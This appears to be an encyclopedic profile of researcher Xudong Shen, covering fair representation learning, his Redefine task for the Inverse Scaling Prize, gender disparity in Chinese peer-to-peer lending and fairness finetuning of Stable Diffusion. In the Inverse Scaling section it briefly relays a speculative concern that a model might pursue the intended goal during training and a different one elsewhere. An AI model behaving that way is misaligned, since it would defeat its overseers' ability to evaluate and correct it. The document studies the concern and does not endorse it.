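# Xudong Shen: research career in AI fairness, model evaluation and AI governance

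## From naval architecture to fair machine learning, 2015–2021

Xudong Shen, who also goes by Oliver, is an artificial intelligence researcher who did his doctorate at the National University of Singapore (NUS) from 2019 to 2024. His first research topic was fairness in machine learning, or how to keep a model's predictions from treating groups of people, such as women and men, differently without good reason. He later worked on tests of language models, bias in image generators and the technical side of AI regulation, and co-founded a startup, Gata. By early 2026 he had turned to reinforcement learning.

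In his CV, Shen (2026) lists a bachelor's degree in naval architecture and ocean engineering from Zhejiang University in China (2015–2019). During the degree, he spent a few months at the University of Trento in Italy in 2017, a summer as a research intern at York University in Canada in 2018, and the following autumn and winter at Waseda University in Japan. On an older version of his homepage, he mentions exploring computational fluid dynamics, satellite imaging and policy research as an undergraduate. He began his doctorate in Singapore in 2019 and interned at Sea AI Lab during part of it.

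Shen's 2021 papers list him under the NUS Graduate School, while his adviser, Mohan Kankanhalli, and his regular co-author Yongkang Wong were in the School of Computing. Kankanhalli was dean of that school from 2016 to 2022 and in 2019 chaired the committee to establish the Graduate School. He has also directed a privacy research centre at the university since 2018. His group works on multimedia computing, computer vision and trustworthy AI, with recent papers on detecting deepfakes, making models forget training data and defending them against adversarial inputs. Kankanhalli's list of former doctoral students has a 2024 entry titled "Fairness in Human Decisions and Artificial Intelligence" under the name Xudong Chen, almost certainly a misspelling of Shen.

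### Group fairness and why its definitions conflict

Group fairness requires a model's predictions or errors to be distributed similarly across groups. Its many versions fall into three families. Independence requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. Separation allows the rates to differ as long as the true outcome explains the difference. It requires equal selection rates across groups among qualified people, and likewise among unqualified people. Calibration requires that, among people who receive the same score, the same share turn out to be qualified in each group.

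Each of these sounds reasonable on its own. Suppose 100 people apply from group A, 60 of them qualified, and 100 from group B, 30 of them qualified. The table compares three ways of selecting among them, with group A's figure listed first.

| Selection rule | People selected | Share of the qualified selected | Share of the unqualified selected | Share of those selected who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
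| Perfect prediction | 60 / 30 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Equal selection rates | 45 / 45 | 75% / 100% | 0% / 21% | 100% / 67% |
| Equal error rates | 56 / 38 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 86% / 63% |

Perfect prediction satisfies separation and calibration but selects twice as many people from A, so independence fails. Forcing equal selection rates means rejecting 15 qualified people from A and accepting 15 unqualified people from B, which violates separation and calibration. The last row shows a more realistic predictor, which makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups. It satisfies separation, but a positive decision is much better evidence of qualification for someone in A than for someone in B.

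When the groups' base rates differ, as they do here (60% and 30%), an informative but imperfect predictor can satisfy at most one of the three requirements exactly. Alexandra Chouldechova and Jon Kleinberg, among others, proved impossibility results of this kind in the 2010s.

### Fairness for a task nobody has named yet

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, asked how much is possible if approximate fairness is good enough. They also added a difficulty of their own: the person who cares about fairness may not know what the data is for. (The journal *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023.)

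Their running example is a company that sells records of people's online behaviour. A buyer might use them to predict loan default, political ideology or sexual orientation. The seller does not know which, and has no particular reason to trust the buyer, but it does control the form of the data. It can replace the raw records with a representation, the list of numbers that a model produces from raw data and uses for later predictions. A fair representation carries little information about group membership, so the hope is that predictions built on it will treat groups similarly.

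Hiding which group people belong to does not guarantee fair selection. Suppose two groups are each half qualified, and each person is reduced to a single bit, which is 1 for qualified people in group A and for unqualified people in group B. The bit is 1 for half of each group, so it does not reveal who belongs to which group. But a buyer who selects everyone with a 1 takes all the qualified people from A and none of the qualified people from B. In this example the bit is also useless for predicting qualification across the whole population, a fact central to the paper.

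Shen and colleagues therefore track two properties, both defined using total variation distance. For probability distributions P and Q, this is TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(e) − Q(e)|, which ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they do not overlap.

- A representation is α-fair if the distance between the two groups' representations is at most α.
- It is β-discriminative for a task if the distance between the representations of people with a positive true label and people with a negative one is at least 1 − β.

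Smaller values of α and β are better. Both definitions can be restated in terms of balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on the two classes. Guessing scores 50%. The best possible classifier can recover the group from an α-fair representation with a balanced accuracy of at most ½ + α/2, and the label from a β-discriminative representation with a balanced accuracy of at least 1 − β/2.

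When α and β are both 0, the representation determines the label and contains no information about the group. The label and any prediction made from the representation are therefore jointly independent of the group, so all three fairness requirements hold at once. This does not contradict the impossibility results, because it can only happen when the groups have equal base rates. The harder part of the paper shows that the guarantee weakens gradually as α and β increase. For each of seven measures of unfairness, the worst case is at most a constant times the larger of α and β, where the constant depends on the base rates and group sizes.

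Four of the seven measures are standard. Statistical parity is the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Disparity of opportunity is the same gap among people whose true label is positive, disparity of regret is the gap among people whose true label is negative, and disparity of odds is the average of the two. The other three are new measures of calibration, covering positive labels, negative labels and their average. The paper introduces them because a stricter existing measure, the largest calibration gap at any single score, can reach its maximum even with a perfect representation if a vanishingly small number of people receive one odd score. The new measures weight each score by how many people receive it. They are not quite interchangeable with the textbook notion of calibration because they cannot fall below half the difference in base rates. The perfect predictor in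 the table above would score 0.15 on them despite being calibrated in the ordinary sense.

Finding the worst case for given α and β requires a search over every possible representation and predictor, which is an infinite space. For the opportunity, regret and odds measures, only three yes-or-no facts about each point of the representation matter: whether the prediction there is positive, which group's distribution has more weight there, and which label's does. These facts sort the points into eight kinds. With four subpopulations (two groups, each with two labels), the problem becomes a linear program with 32 unknown probabilities, which standard software solves exactly. The calibration measures need four such facts and 64 unknowns. The reduction loses nothing, so the bounds are tight, meaning that some representation and predictor reach them. For statistical parity the bound is α, which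 earlier researchers had already proved.

When base rates differ, α and β cannot both be 0, and the paper gives an inequality for the trade-off. For two equally large groups with base rates of 60% and 30%, it is β ≥ 0.091 − 0.303α, so hiding the group completely (α = 0) limits balanced accuracy to about 95%. The actual limit in this case is lower. A predictor with α = 0 has to select from both groups at the same rate, and it does best by selecting 60 of the 100 applicants in each. It then selects all 90 qualified applicants but also 30 of the 110 unqualified ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86%.

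### Training and measured results

The seller has no labels for the unknown task, so the encoder (the network that produces the representation) trains on a substitute task, such as reconstructing the original record, which pushes it to keep as much information as it can. A penalty then pulls the two groups' representations together. Shen and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy for this penalty. Total variation distance would be the natural choice, but it provides no gradient for training a neural network when the two distributions do not overlap, and it is hard to estimate from samples. Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar people's representations are within each group with how similar they are across groups. With a suitable similarity function, it reaches zero only when the two distributions match.

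They describe training as a game. A learner minimises the stand-in loss plus λ times the penalty, and a regulator raises λ while the penalty exceeds a tolerance and lowers it otherwise. In practice, the regulator's part is a simple search over values of λ. The encoder needs group labels only during training. In one image experiment, a biased estimate of the penalty cut accuracy on object shape from about 85% to 69%.

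The tests use five datasets, and the later classifiers are trained without any fairness constraint. On Adult, a set of US census records, gender is the sensitive attribute, and the task is to predict whether income exceeds $50,000, which is not used to train the encoder. From a representation trained only to reconstruct the records, a neural network predicts gender with 84.6% balanced accuracy and income with 81.1%. With the fairness penalty, these fall to 57.3% and 68.1%, and the statistical parity gap shrinks from 0.177 to 0.029. Predictions become much fairer, but the 13-point drop in income accuracy is large. A different kernel setting gives 73.3% on income and 61.1% on gender. The fairest of the four rival methods reaches only 61.0% on income and 62.8% on gender, although the rival methods are normally trained with the task's labels and here are trained without them.

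On Adult, the theoretical bound on statistical parity is 0.146, which is informative. The bound on disparity of opportunity is 1, the largest possible value, so it guarantees nothing, even though the measured gap was only 0.038. The authors concede that some of the worst-case bounds "aren't very useful", and a footnote explains that they judge usefulness against the rule of thumb US regulators use to compare selection rates in hiring.

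Their method gets its best results on MPI3D, a set of photographs of objects mounted on a mechanical arm, where object colour is the sensitive attribute and is unrelated to the other attributes. Accuracy in predicting colour falls from 93.5% to 50.7%, close to chance, while accuracy on shape rises from 80.4% to 84.6%. The bounds on disparity of opportunity fall to between 0.11 and 0.34, depending on the task, and the measured gaps are 0.012 or less. When they make shape correlate with colour, accuracy on shape falls as the correlation grows, while accuracy on the unrelated attributes barely changes, as the trade-off predicts.

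Removing sensitive information was harder with faces. The encoder trained on 3.1 million photographs from the VGGFace2 dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute and face recognition as the stand-in task. The paper's term "gender-blind" overstates the result. Logistic regression recovers gender with only 52.6% balanced accuracy, but a support vector machine, a stronger classifier, still reaches 75.7%, down from 97.3%. α is therefore at least 0.51, and so is the bound on statistical parity. Face recognition also became less accurate, with the system ranking the right face first 34.3% of the time, down from 49.9%.

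The authors then predicted facial attributes in CelebA, a separate dataset of face images. For grey hair, disparity of opportunity fell from 0.243 to 0.076 with no loss of accuracy. For lipstick, accuracy dropped from 89.9% to 78.8% and the statistical parity gap was still 0.511. For moustaches, disparity of opportunity did not improve (0.476 before, 0.483 after). The authors say in summary that all seven measures improve greatly while accuracy stays level, which fits most of the ten attributes they highlight but not all.

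### What the guarantee leaves out

The largest gap in the guarantee is for tasks on which the representation is a poor predictor. Shen and colleagues reply that predictions on such tasks would be inaccurate anyway, so nobody is likely to deploy them. This is plausible for a lender who wants loans repaid but much less so for a buyer who means to discriminate, and the paper's setting allows for adversarial buyers. Shen and colleagues leave open what stronger guarantees might follow if buyers could be trusted to aim for accuracy.

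The seller also cannot calculate the bounds in advance, because both β and the base rates depend on labels that only the buyer has. For an unknown task, the theorem therefore guarantees only that if the representation turns out to predict the label well, the predictions will be roughly fair. The value of α is uncertain too, since the experiments estimate it from how well a trained network guesses the group, and a stronger network might guess better. Wider and deeper networks brought only marginal improvements, which is reassuring but does not prove that no network could do much better.

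The theorem also assumes that the data distribution does not change. In concurrent work, Tosca Lechner and colleagues showed that predictions from a fair representation can still have large gaps in statistical parity and odds if the distribution can shift arbitrarily. The two results are compatible, but a seller cannot rely on the bounds if customers apply the data to a different population.

Independent tests of Shen's method are hard to find. Later work has approached the estimation problem in other ways. In *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023) proposed a framework that, with high probability, keeps unfairness below a user-chosen limit for all later models and tasks. Mislav Balunović and colleagues had shown in 2022 how to verify the total variation criterion with high probability if the probability density of each group's data is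 known. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) calls that assumption "quite significant", and a seller of messy behavioural records would surely find it hard to meet.

### A side project on motion

Shen's other 2021 paper is about recognising motion rather than fairness, but it too concerns what a representation should keep and what it should discard. Ziwei Xu, another of Kankanhalli's doctoral students, led it, with Shen as second author. *Unsupervised Motion Representation Learning with Capsule Autoencoders* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents a network meant to recognise a movement from any viewing angle or position, without labelled examples. The network cuts a trajectory into short snippets, matches each to a small set of learned templates, and assembles the snippets into templates for the whole movement. For every template, it records separately how strongly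 the template applies and how it is rotated, stretched or moved in the input. On a synthetic dataset of 20 movement patterns, the model reached 69.3% accuracy with 277,000 parameters, while the best conventional network reached 57.6% with about seven times as many. On his homepage, Shen describes the paper as learning representations with "built-in interpretability", by which he means part–whole relationships. One can plot the templates and see which parts make up which movement. The plots show simple lines and hooks at the lower level and shapes resembling the dataset's patterns at the upper one, and rotating an input by up to ten degrees leaves the choice of templates mostly unchanged. This is a modest sense of interpretability, because it rests on inspecting templates from synthetic data and not on testing whether people understand the model's decisions better. The paper also states that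 the method isolates motion from sensitive information such as gender and race, after noting in its introduction that gait alone can reveal a person's identity. Xu, Shen and colleagues did not check that claim by training a classifier to recover gender from the representation, which is the test Shen applied to faces in his own paper.

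## Testing language models and the Redefine task, 2022–2026

In 2022 Shen began publishing on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most of this work had dozens or hundreds of authors. The exception is Redefine, a test that Shen submitted alone to a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. It checks whether a model follows a new definition given in the prompt instead of the usual one.

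### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models get predictably better at predicting text when developers give them more parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), more data and more computing power. Most of their other abilities improve too. In inverse scaling, performance on a task instead gets worse as models get larger or train with more computation. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that ran from June to October 2022, offered up to $250,000 for examples of it.

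The organisers, most of them at New York University or the research group FAR AI, tied the contest to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Developers train language models to predict text but want them to do other things, such as give true answers or write working code. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues treat prediction as a proxy for those aims in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). If a model gets better at the proxy and worse at the real task, the training may be producing the wrong behaviour, and more scale will make the problem worse. The organisers wrote in *Inverse Scaling Prize*, their 2022 announcement of the first-round winners, that they were looking for cases where training "teaches behaviors that could become dangerous".

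McKenzie and colleagues also worried, more speculatively, that a system might pursue the intended goal during training and a different one elsewhere, and that this might only show up in models large enough to tell the two situations apart. They knew of no such case in 2023, and none of the winning tasks tests for it.

Entrants had to supply at least 300 examples, an argument for why the task mattered, and results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task could not win by exploiting quirks of the public models. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, one more than planned. Nobody won a second prize ($20,000) or the grand prize ($100,000), largely because many entries that showed inverse scaling did not show that the failure would have serious real-world consequences.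 Shen's entry was one of four winners in the first round.

### How Redefine works

A typical prompt tells the model to "Redefine π as 462" and then asks for the first digit of π. The right answer is 4, and a model that uses the usual value will answer 3.

Each example comes with two possible completions, one for the new definition and one for the old. The scorer looks up the probability that the model gives to each and rescales the two so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 2% and "3" a probability of 1%, with the other 97% spread over other continuations. The rescaled figures are 67% and 33%, and the answer counts as correct. Because there are only two options, guessing scores 50%. A good score does not mean that the model would have written the right answer if left to write freely.

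Shen expected larger models to do worse because they would become more "confident and stubborn" about the usual meanings of symbols and words. His first version, redefine-math, covered only symbols. For the second round he added ordinary words redefined to mean their opposites, and the final dataset has 1,244 examples. The organisers had crowd workers answer a random sample, and the workers' answers all matched Shen's labels. This check matters because any dataset with enough wrong labels will show inverse scaling, since better models will disagree with it more often.

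Redefining π as 462 is artificial, but it tests an ability that models need when they look things up. If a search result contradicts what a model learned in training, a model that cannot set its training aside will keep giving the outdated answer.

### Results on the models of 2022

The trends were noisy, but in every series of models that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the largest model did worse on Redefine than the smallest. All the series started above 50%, and more than half ended at or below it. The series with extra training to follow instructions or behave like a helpful assistant showed the same decline.

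Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with model size up to a point and then rose again, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Performance on one task rose with size throughout, and on the other four, including Redefine, it still fell. The table gives PaLM's accuracy on Redefine by number of parameters, in billions (B).

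| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| One worked example, chosen at random for each question | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| The same worked example for every question | 69.3% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| The same example, with step-by-step reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

A single example removed the decline, raising the largest model's accuracy by 21 to 25 points and slightly lowering the smallest model's. An earlier version of the Google paper had reported that accuracy on Redefine fell as models grew even with an example, because of an error in the contest's first data release. The corrected data gave the flat result in the second row. McKenzie and colleagues found that examples helped at every size of Gopher, a DeepMind model series, but didn't change the direction of the trend.

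With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy now rises with model size, though Wei and colleagues point out that most of the rise comes from the small models doing badly. The largest model gained only six points over the same example without reasoning, and its 71.4% is no better than the smallest model's score with no help at all. In this condition the model also has to write out its answer, and only an exact match counts, so 50% is no longer the score for guessing. Redefine was clearly harder to fix than Modus Tollens, a logic task from the same contest on which reasoning brought every PaLM model above 99%.

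### Why larger models did worse

The organisers have given two explanations. When they announced the second-round winners in January 2023, they used Redefine as an example of a task that contains an easier "distractor" task, in this case answering with the usual definition. They suggested that small models can do neither task, medium-sized models learn the distractor and give wrong answers confidently, and large enough models should eventually learn the intended task. Wei and colleagues favour this explanation for the contest's tasks in general, though they call it speculative.

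In their paper later that year, the organisers moved Redefine to a different category, "strong prior". Larger models have absorbed more information in training, and according to this explanation, they rely on it more heavily when it conflicts with the prompt.

The accounts overlap, because a strong prior makes the distractor easy, but they lead to different predictions. The distractor account implies U-shaped scaling, in which performance recovers at some larger model size. McKenzie and colleagues thought the effect of strong priors in future models was hard to predict, because models might learn when to trust the prompt, or the influence of the training data might keep growing.

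The distractor account does not easily explain the small models' scores. They should be guessing, but PaLM's smallest model scored 71.5%, and every other series also started above chance. Copying probably explains some of this. In the π example, the right answer is the first digit of a number that appears just before the question, so a model with little idea of what π is could still get it by repeating recent text. In a worked example that Wei and colleagues used, the model must view a number as text and give the first digit of 998+109. The right answer, 9, can also be copied because it is the first character of the expression, while the wrong answer, 1, requires working out that the sum is 1,107. If copying is common, part of the fall from 71.5% happened because larger models stopped getting answers right by copying, not because they became less flexible. This cannot explain the whole fall,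 because the largest PaLM model scored below 50%, which means it chose the old meaning more often than the new one.

McKenzie and colleagues tested copies of Anthropic's models saved at different stages of training. The small models improved on Redefine as they saw more text, but the large ones improved and then got worse. This is consistent with models learning to use the prompt first, and only later learning the usual meanings well enough for those to override the prompt.

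A strong prior cannot be the whole explanation either. One example would hardly raise the largest PaLM model's score from 44% to 69% if the model were unable to set the usual meaning aside. Much of its failure seems to have been a failure to understand the task. Still, 69% is a poor score on questions that people find trivial even without an example.

The effect also appeared outside Shen's dataset. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), by Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone and colleagues, describes a similar test in Python. The prompt swaps two built-in functions, so that `len` prints text and `print` measures length. The larger the model, the more it favoured code that used the functions' original names, which is wrong after the swap. McKenzie and colleagues class this as another case of a strong prior.

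### Whether the finding lasted

The 2022 results cover models that are now several generations old, most of which were not trained to follow instructions. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on some of the contest's tasks in 2023, but neither GPT-4 nor, apparently, any 2026 model has a published score on Redefine. Evidence about newer models comes from tests similar to Shen's.

The closest study is *Pitfalls of Scale* (2025), in which Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues tested 19 models on new values for 15 constants, including π and the speed of light, and for 16 units of measurement. Some prompts assign a new number, such as 500 for π, and others swap two constants, so that π, for example, takes the value of Planck's constant. The questions have three levels of difficulty. The easiest mostly ask for a first digit, as in Shen's example, and the hardest need several steps of calculation. Stringli and colleagues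 call an answer "anchored" if it would have been right under the usual value.

Anchoring rose steeply with size in Meta's Llama 3 models on the hardest questions with the more extreme swaps. With multiple-choice answers, the rate was 20% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 93% at 405 billion. When the models wrote their own answers, the rates were 20%, 33% and 53%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help in general, and the extended thinking mode of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced anchoring only slightly. Worked examples helped more, and gave the lowest anchoring rate for half of the models.

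On the easiest questions, by contrast, with the most unrealistic assigned values, the largest Llama model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with thinking turned off) gave no anchored answers in either format. Some other large models still did, including Mistral Large, which anchored on a third of these questions when writing freely. But the strongest models of early 2025 no longer fell back on the old value when asked something like Shen's original question.

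There are several reasons to be careful with the steep rise on the hard questions. Each percentage is based on only 15 questions, so one answer changes it by almost seven points. A model also has to solve a physics problem to give the answer that used to be right, and the smallest Llama model solved only 53% of the hard ones before any redefinition, compared with 73% for the largest. Averaged over the three levels, refusals made up more than half of the smallest model's wrong free-form answers, compared with about 1% for the largest.

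Stringli and colleagues acknowledge that larger models gave more correct answers after the redefinitions as well as more anchored ones. Both can increase because free-form answers can also be nonsense, which large models produce less often. In Shen's two-option format, more anchoring would mean lower accuracy. With free-form answers it doesn't, so the study shows that one kind of error grows with model size but is weaker evidence of inverse scaling in the contest's sense.

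Some of the hard questions are also ambiguous. One assigns π a new value, then asks for the surface area of the Earth. A sensible person might well give the real area, since redefining a symbol does not change the size of the planet. Stringli and colleagues did not test people on their questions, relying instead on the contest's finding that humans handle redefinitions easily. But the crowd workers behind that finding had answered much simpler questions.

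*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) is closer to the second half of Shen's dataset, the redefined words. Goworek and Dubossarsky paired 30 common words in every possible order, which gives 870 redefinitions, and tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an Alibaba model from 2024. For example, one prompt tells the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then asks it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. Averaged over all the pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the newly correct word from 0% to 59% and lowered the probability of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%.

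The model did not follow the redefinition reliably, though. If an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs came between the instruction and the question, the model went back to favouring "mouse". The same sentence had almost no effect when there was no redefinition. Shen's hypothesis was that knowledge from training overrides the prompt, whereas here one part of the prompt weakens another and the model returns to the word's usual meaning. Goworek and Dubossarsky did not let the model reason before answering, and they tested only one model, so their results cannot show whether size makes this better or worse.

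Two other papers from 2026 suggest that prior knowledge still competes with the prompt in newer systems. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) tested eight models that take images as well as text. The prompt stated a scale for the scene, which the experimenters multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. The models' estimates should have changed in proportion. For four of the eight, a tenfold change in the stated scale typically changed the answer only about fivefold, and every model was most accurate at the original, realistic scale. Estimates were drawn more strongly towards realistic values when the objects were easy to recognise, as would be expected if the models were relying on prior knowledge.

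The second paper, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, concerns a job that companies give to language models, labelling toxic comments according to a definition in the prompt. In its tests, adding information to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial mistakes, and high-confidence mistakes were especially hard to correct. A Caltech summary of research on such labelling adds that models did better when their own understanding of the task already matched the dataset's definition. This is much closer to the practical failure that Shen and the organisers had in mind than a question about π is. But neither paper shows the surprising part of the original result, that larger models do worse.

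### Projects with many authors

Shen is also an author of five large collaborative projects on testing and training language models. His CV gives a one-line summary of each but does not describe his part in them.

The largest project, BIG-bench (450 authors), is a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing which abilities improve with scale. NL-Augmenter (125 authors) provides over 100 ways of altering a text, for checking whether the changes affect a model's answers. Yizhong Wang led a benchmark of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions (40 authors, 2022). In the project's experiments, training a model on such instructions improved its performance on tasks it had never seen.

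The two projects from 2025 are closer to AI safety and to Shen's earlier interest in fairness. SHADES, led by Margaret Mitchell with 55 authors, tests language models for stereotypes in many languages and whether stereotypes carry over from one language to another. MSTS, led by Paul Röttger with 22 authors, tests the safety of models that accept images. Its main finding, as Shen summarises it, is that prompts combining an image with text lead to more safety failures than text-only prompts.

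## Measuring bias in lending and correcting it in image generators, 2022–2024

After his paper on fair representations, which concerned future decisions, Shen led two fairness papers about systems already in use: a Chinese lending platform and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Who gets a loan

On a peer-to-peer lending platform, people ask for loans online and individual investors choose which ones to fund. *Gender Animus Can Still Exist Under Favorable Disparate Impact* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether investors on a prominent Chinese platform treat women and men differently, and why. Shen's CV describes the data as "million-scale" panel data, which are records that follow loans over time. Shen wrote the paper with Tianhui Tan and Jussi Keppo, who were at NUS, and Tuan Q. Phan, who was at the University of Hong Kong. FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing,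 published it in 2023.

Earlier studies of such platforms had looked for disparate treatment, in which a decision depends directly on gender. Shen and his co-authors measured disparate impact, a difference in outcomes that the legitimate purpose of the decision does not justify, whether or not anyone used gender directly. US fair-lending law prohibits certain practices of both kinds, but a plaintiff alleging disparate impact must identify the specific policy that causes it. Shen and his co-authors used a broader test. They treated earning a return as an investor's legitimate purpose, so any gender gap in funding among loans with the same actual return counts as disparate impact.

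The two measures can produce different results. Suppose investors favor teachers more than teachers' repayments justify, and female borrowers are more likely than male borrowers to be teachers. A study that compares female teachers with male teachers would find no gap, even though women as a group get more funding than their returns warrant. Holding occupation fixed hides part of the effect, a problem known as included variable bias.

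Measuring disparate impact is harder because nobody knows what return a rejected loan would have earned. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2022) describe a two-stage solution in *Unwarranted Gender Disparity and Its Drivers in Online P2P Lending*, conference slides on an earlier version of the study. They first use a survival model, which estimates how long borrowers keep paying, to predict from a loan's characteristics what share the borrower will repay. Multiplying that share by one plus the interest rate gives the return. For example, a borrower who repays 90% of what is due on a loan at 20% interest returns 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, a gain of 8%. They then relate funding decisions to gender and these predicted returns. They repeat both stages on resampled data so that the second stage's results reflect the uncertainty in the first.

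This works if rejected loans would have performed like funded loans with the same recorded characteristics. If investors responded to something not in the records, such as the tone of a borrower's message, the predictions for rejected loans could be wrong.

At the same actual return, women were 3.97% more likely than men to get funding. At least 37.1% of this advantage was indirect or worked through proxies such as occupation. Measuring only disparate treatment underestimated the advantage by 44.6%, which would put it at about 2.2%.

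### Favouring women while holding them to a higher standard

The "animus" in the title refers to a second finding, that female borrowers needed a 2% higher expected return to secure funding. Shen and colleagues interpret this as taste-based discrimination, meaning that investors dislike lending to women and will give up some return to avoid it. They attribute the overall advantage to statistical discrimination, in which investors accurately predict returns using gender and other imperfect information.

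An invented example shows how both can be true. Loans to men return 0% on average and loans to women 6%. Investors can judge an individual loan only roughly, so they estimate its return as the midpoint between its apparent return and the average for the borrower's gender. They require an expected return of 5% from men and 7% from women. If a man's loan and a woman's loan both appear to return 9%, investors expect 4.5% from his and 7.5% from hers. They fund only hers, even though they require a higher return from women. A man's loan must appear to return 10% to be funded, and a woman's only 8%.

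A higher bar for women implies dislike only if investors' beliefs are accurate. If investors underestimate how well women repay, they will turn down women whose true expected return is above the bar, even if they apply the same bar to everyone. From outside, this looks like dislike. The distinction matters for policy because better information can correct a mistaken belief but not dislike.

This is the central problem in the slides. In their model, discrimination can arise because lenders hold women and men to different standards, expect different average returns from them, or believe the signs of a good loan are more reliable for one gender than the other. In the simplest version, only one number can be estimated from the data for each gender, the point at which a loan looks good enough to fund, and many combinations of the three causes produce the same number.

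Interest rates on the platform are public, so researchers can observe how the cut-off moves as the rate changes, which gives them a second number. A loan also goes ahead only if investors pledge the full amount, and as the number of investors grows, the most lenient ones effectively decide the outcome. In this model, loans above a certain interest rate face a different set of investors' standards from loans below it, so researchers can work out all three drivers if the data cover both sides. However, the results then describe the most lenient investors rather than typical ones.

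The 37.1% and 44.6% figures appear in both the August 2022 slides and the published paper, but the explanation changed. In the slides, Shen and colleagues concluded only that investors must have preferred lending to women or believed that women repay better. They called it unrealistic to assume that investors' beliefs were accurate, and reported that investors greatly overrated the reliability of their information, which was below 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the published paper, investors predict returns accurately and prefer lending to men. The evidence that women had an advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence about why.

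Other studies of online lending have mixed results on both points. *Gender Discrimination In Online Peer-To-Peer Credit Lending*, also based on one of China's largest platforms, is closest to Shen's account. It found that women were more likely to get funding, paid higher interest and defaulted less, and concluded that statistical and taste-based discrimination coexist. An Asian Development Bank Institute article reports that women were better credit risks but no more likely to get funding, so they had to offer lenders higher profits for the same chance. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), a study of human evaluators in micro-lending, found that the evaluators' preferences and beliefs both favoured women. These results need not contradict one another, because platforms differ in who makes the decision and what information they can see, but they are a reason not to generalise from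 one platform.

Shen and his co-authors describe the platform as a valuable alternative source of credit, where support for women "naturally emerges from the rational crowd". They also warn that a result that favours a group overall can hide discrimination against that group, which an audit of approval rates alone would miss.

### Choosing the mix of people in generated images

Shen's other applied project came from a research internship at Sea AI Lab, part of the Singapore technology company Sea Limited. He worked with Chao Du, Tianyu Pang and Min Lin at the lab. Shen dates the internship to 2022–2023 on his homepage and to 2022–2024 in his CV. The resulting paper was an oral presentation at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, and Shen lists the paper in his CV as being in the top 1.2%.

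A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. When the prompt names an occupation but no gender or race, Stable Diffusion tends to draw men, and for many occupations almost only men. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) define fairness as matching a target distribution that the user chooses, such as half women and half men. This resembles independence, the group fairness criterion that requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, except that the user can choose unequal rates.

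A distribution describes many images together, but training requires a target for each one. The method therefore generates a batch of images from the same prompt, uses a classifier to estimate the gender of each face, and assigns each image a target gender so that the batch matches the desired distribution with as little change as possible.

Take ten portraits, nine of which the classifier labels male, with a target of half. The simple approach would be to keep the one female portrait, mark the four least clearly male portraits for change, and leave the other five alone. But ten independent draws from a balanced distribution produce exactly five women only about a quarter of the time, so insisting on five is too strict. The method instead imagines flipping a coin ten times to decide how many portraits should be female, gives those places to the most female-looking portraits, and averages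 over all the possible results. Ranked from most to least female-looking, the portraits get a female target with these probabilities:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a female target | 99.9% | 98.9% | 94.5% | 82.8% | 62.3% | 37.7% | 17.2% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The gender experiment uses only targets with at least 80% confidence. In this example, the first portrait stays female, training pushes the next three towards female, the fifth and sixth get no push, and the last four stay male. The size of the push is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the classifier confidently disagrees with the target.

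Used alone, this loss could ruin the images. A second loss therefore penalises differences between each image and the one the original model produces from the same noise. The penalty is strongest when the original image already matches its target and weakest on faces that need to change. A third loss keeps faces realistic by comparing each one with the most similar face in a collection of real photographs.

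### Training through every step

All of these losses apply to the finished image. Reducing them requires the gradient, which indicates how a small change to the model's parameters would change the loss. This is difficult because the model runs about 20 times to make one image, each time on the output of the previous run. A small change in an early step alters every later step, and the effects multiply. If each step enlarged a change by a factor of 1.5, twenty steps would enlarge it more than 3,000 times.

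In simplified notation, the exact gradient of the final image with respect to the parameters θ is

−Σ Aₜ Bₜ ∂εₜ/∂θ,

where εₜ is the model's estimate of the noise at step t, Aₜ is the weight of that estimate in the final image, and Bₜ accounts for its influence on all later estimates. Bₜ is the source of the trouble, because it contains products of the derivatives of the later steps and grows exponentially towards the noisy end of the process. Shen and colleagues tried the exact gradient on a simple task, making the output resemble one fixed image, and the loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds of training.

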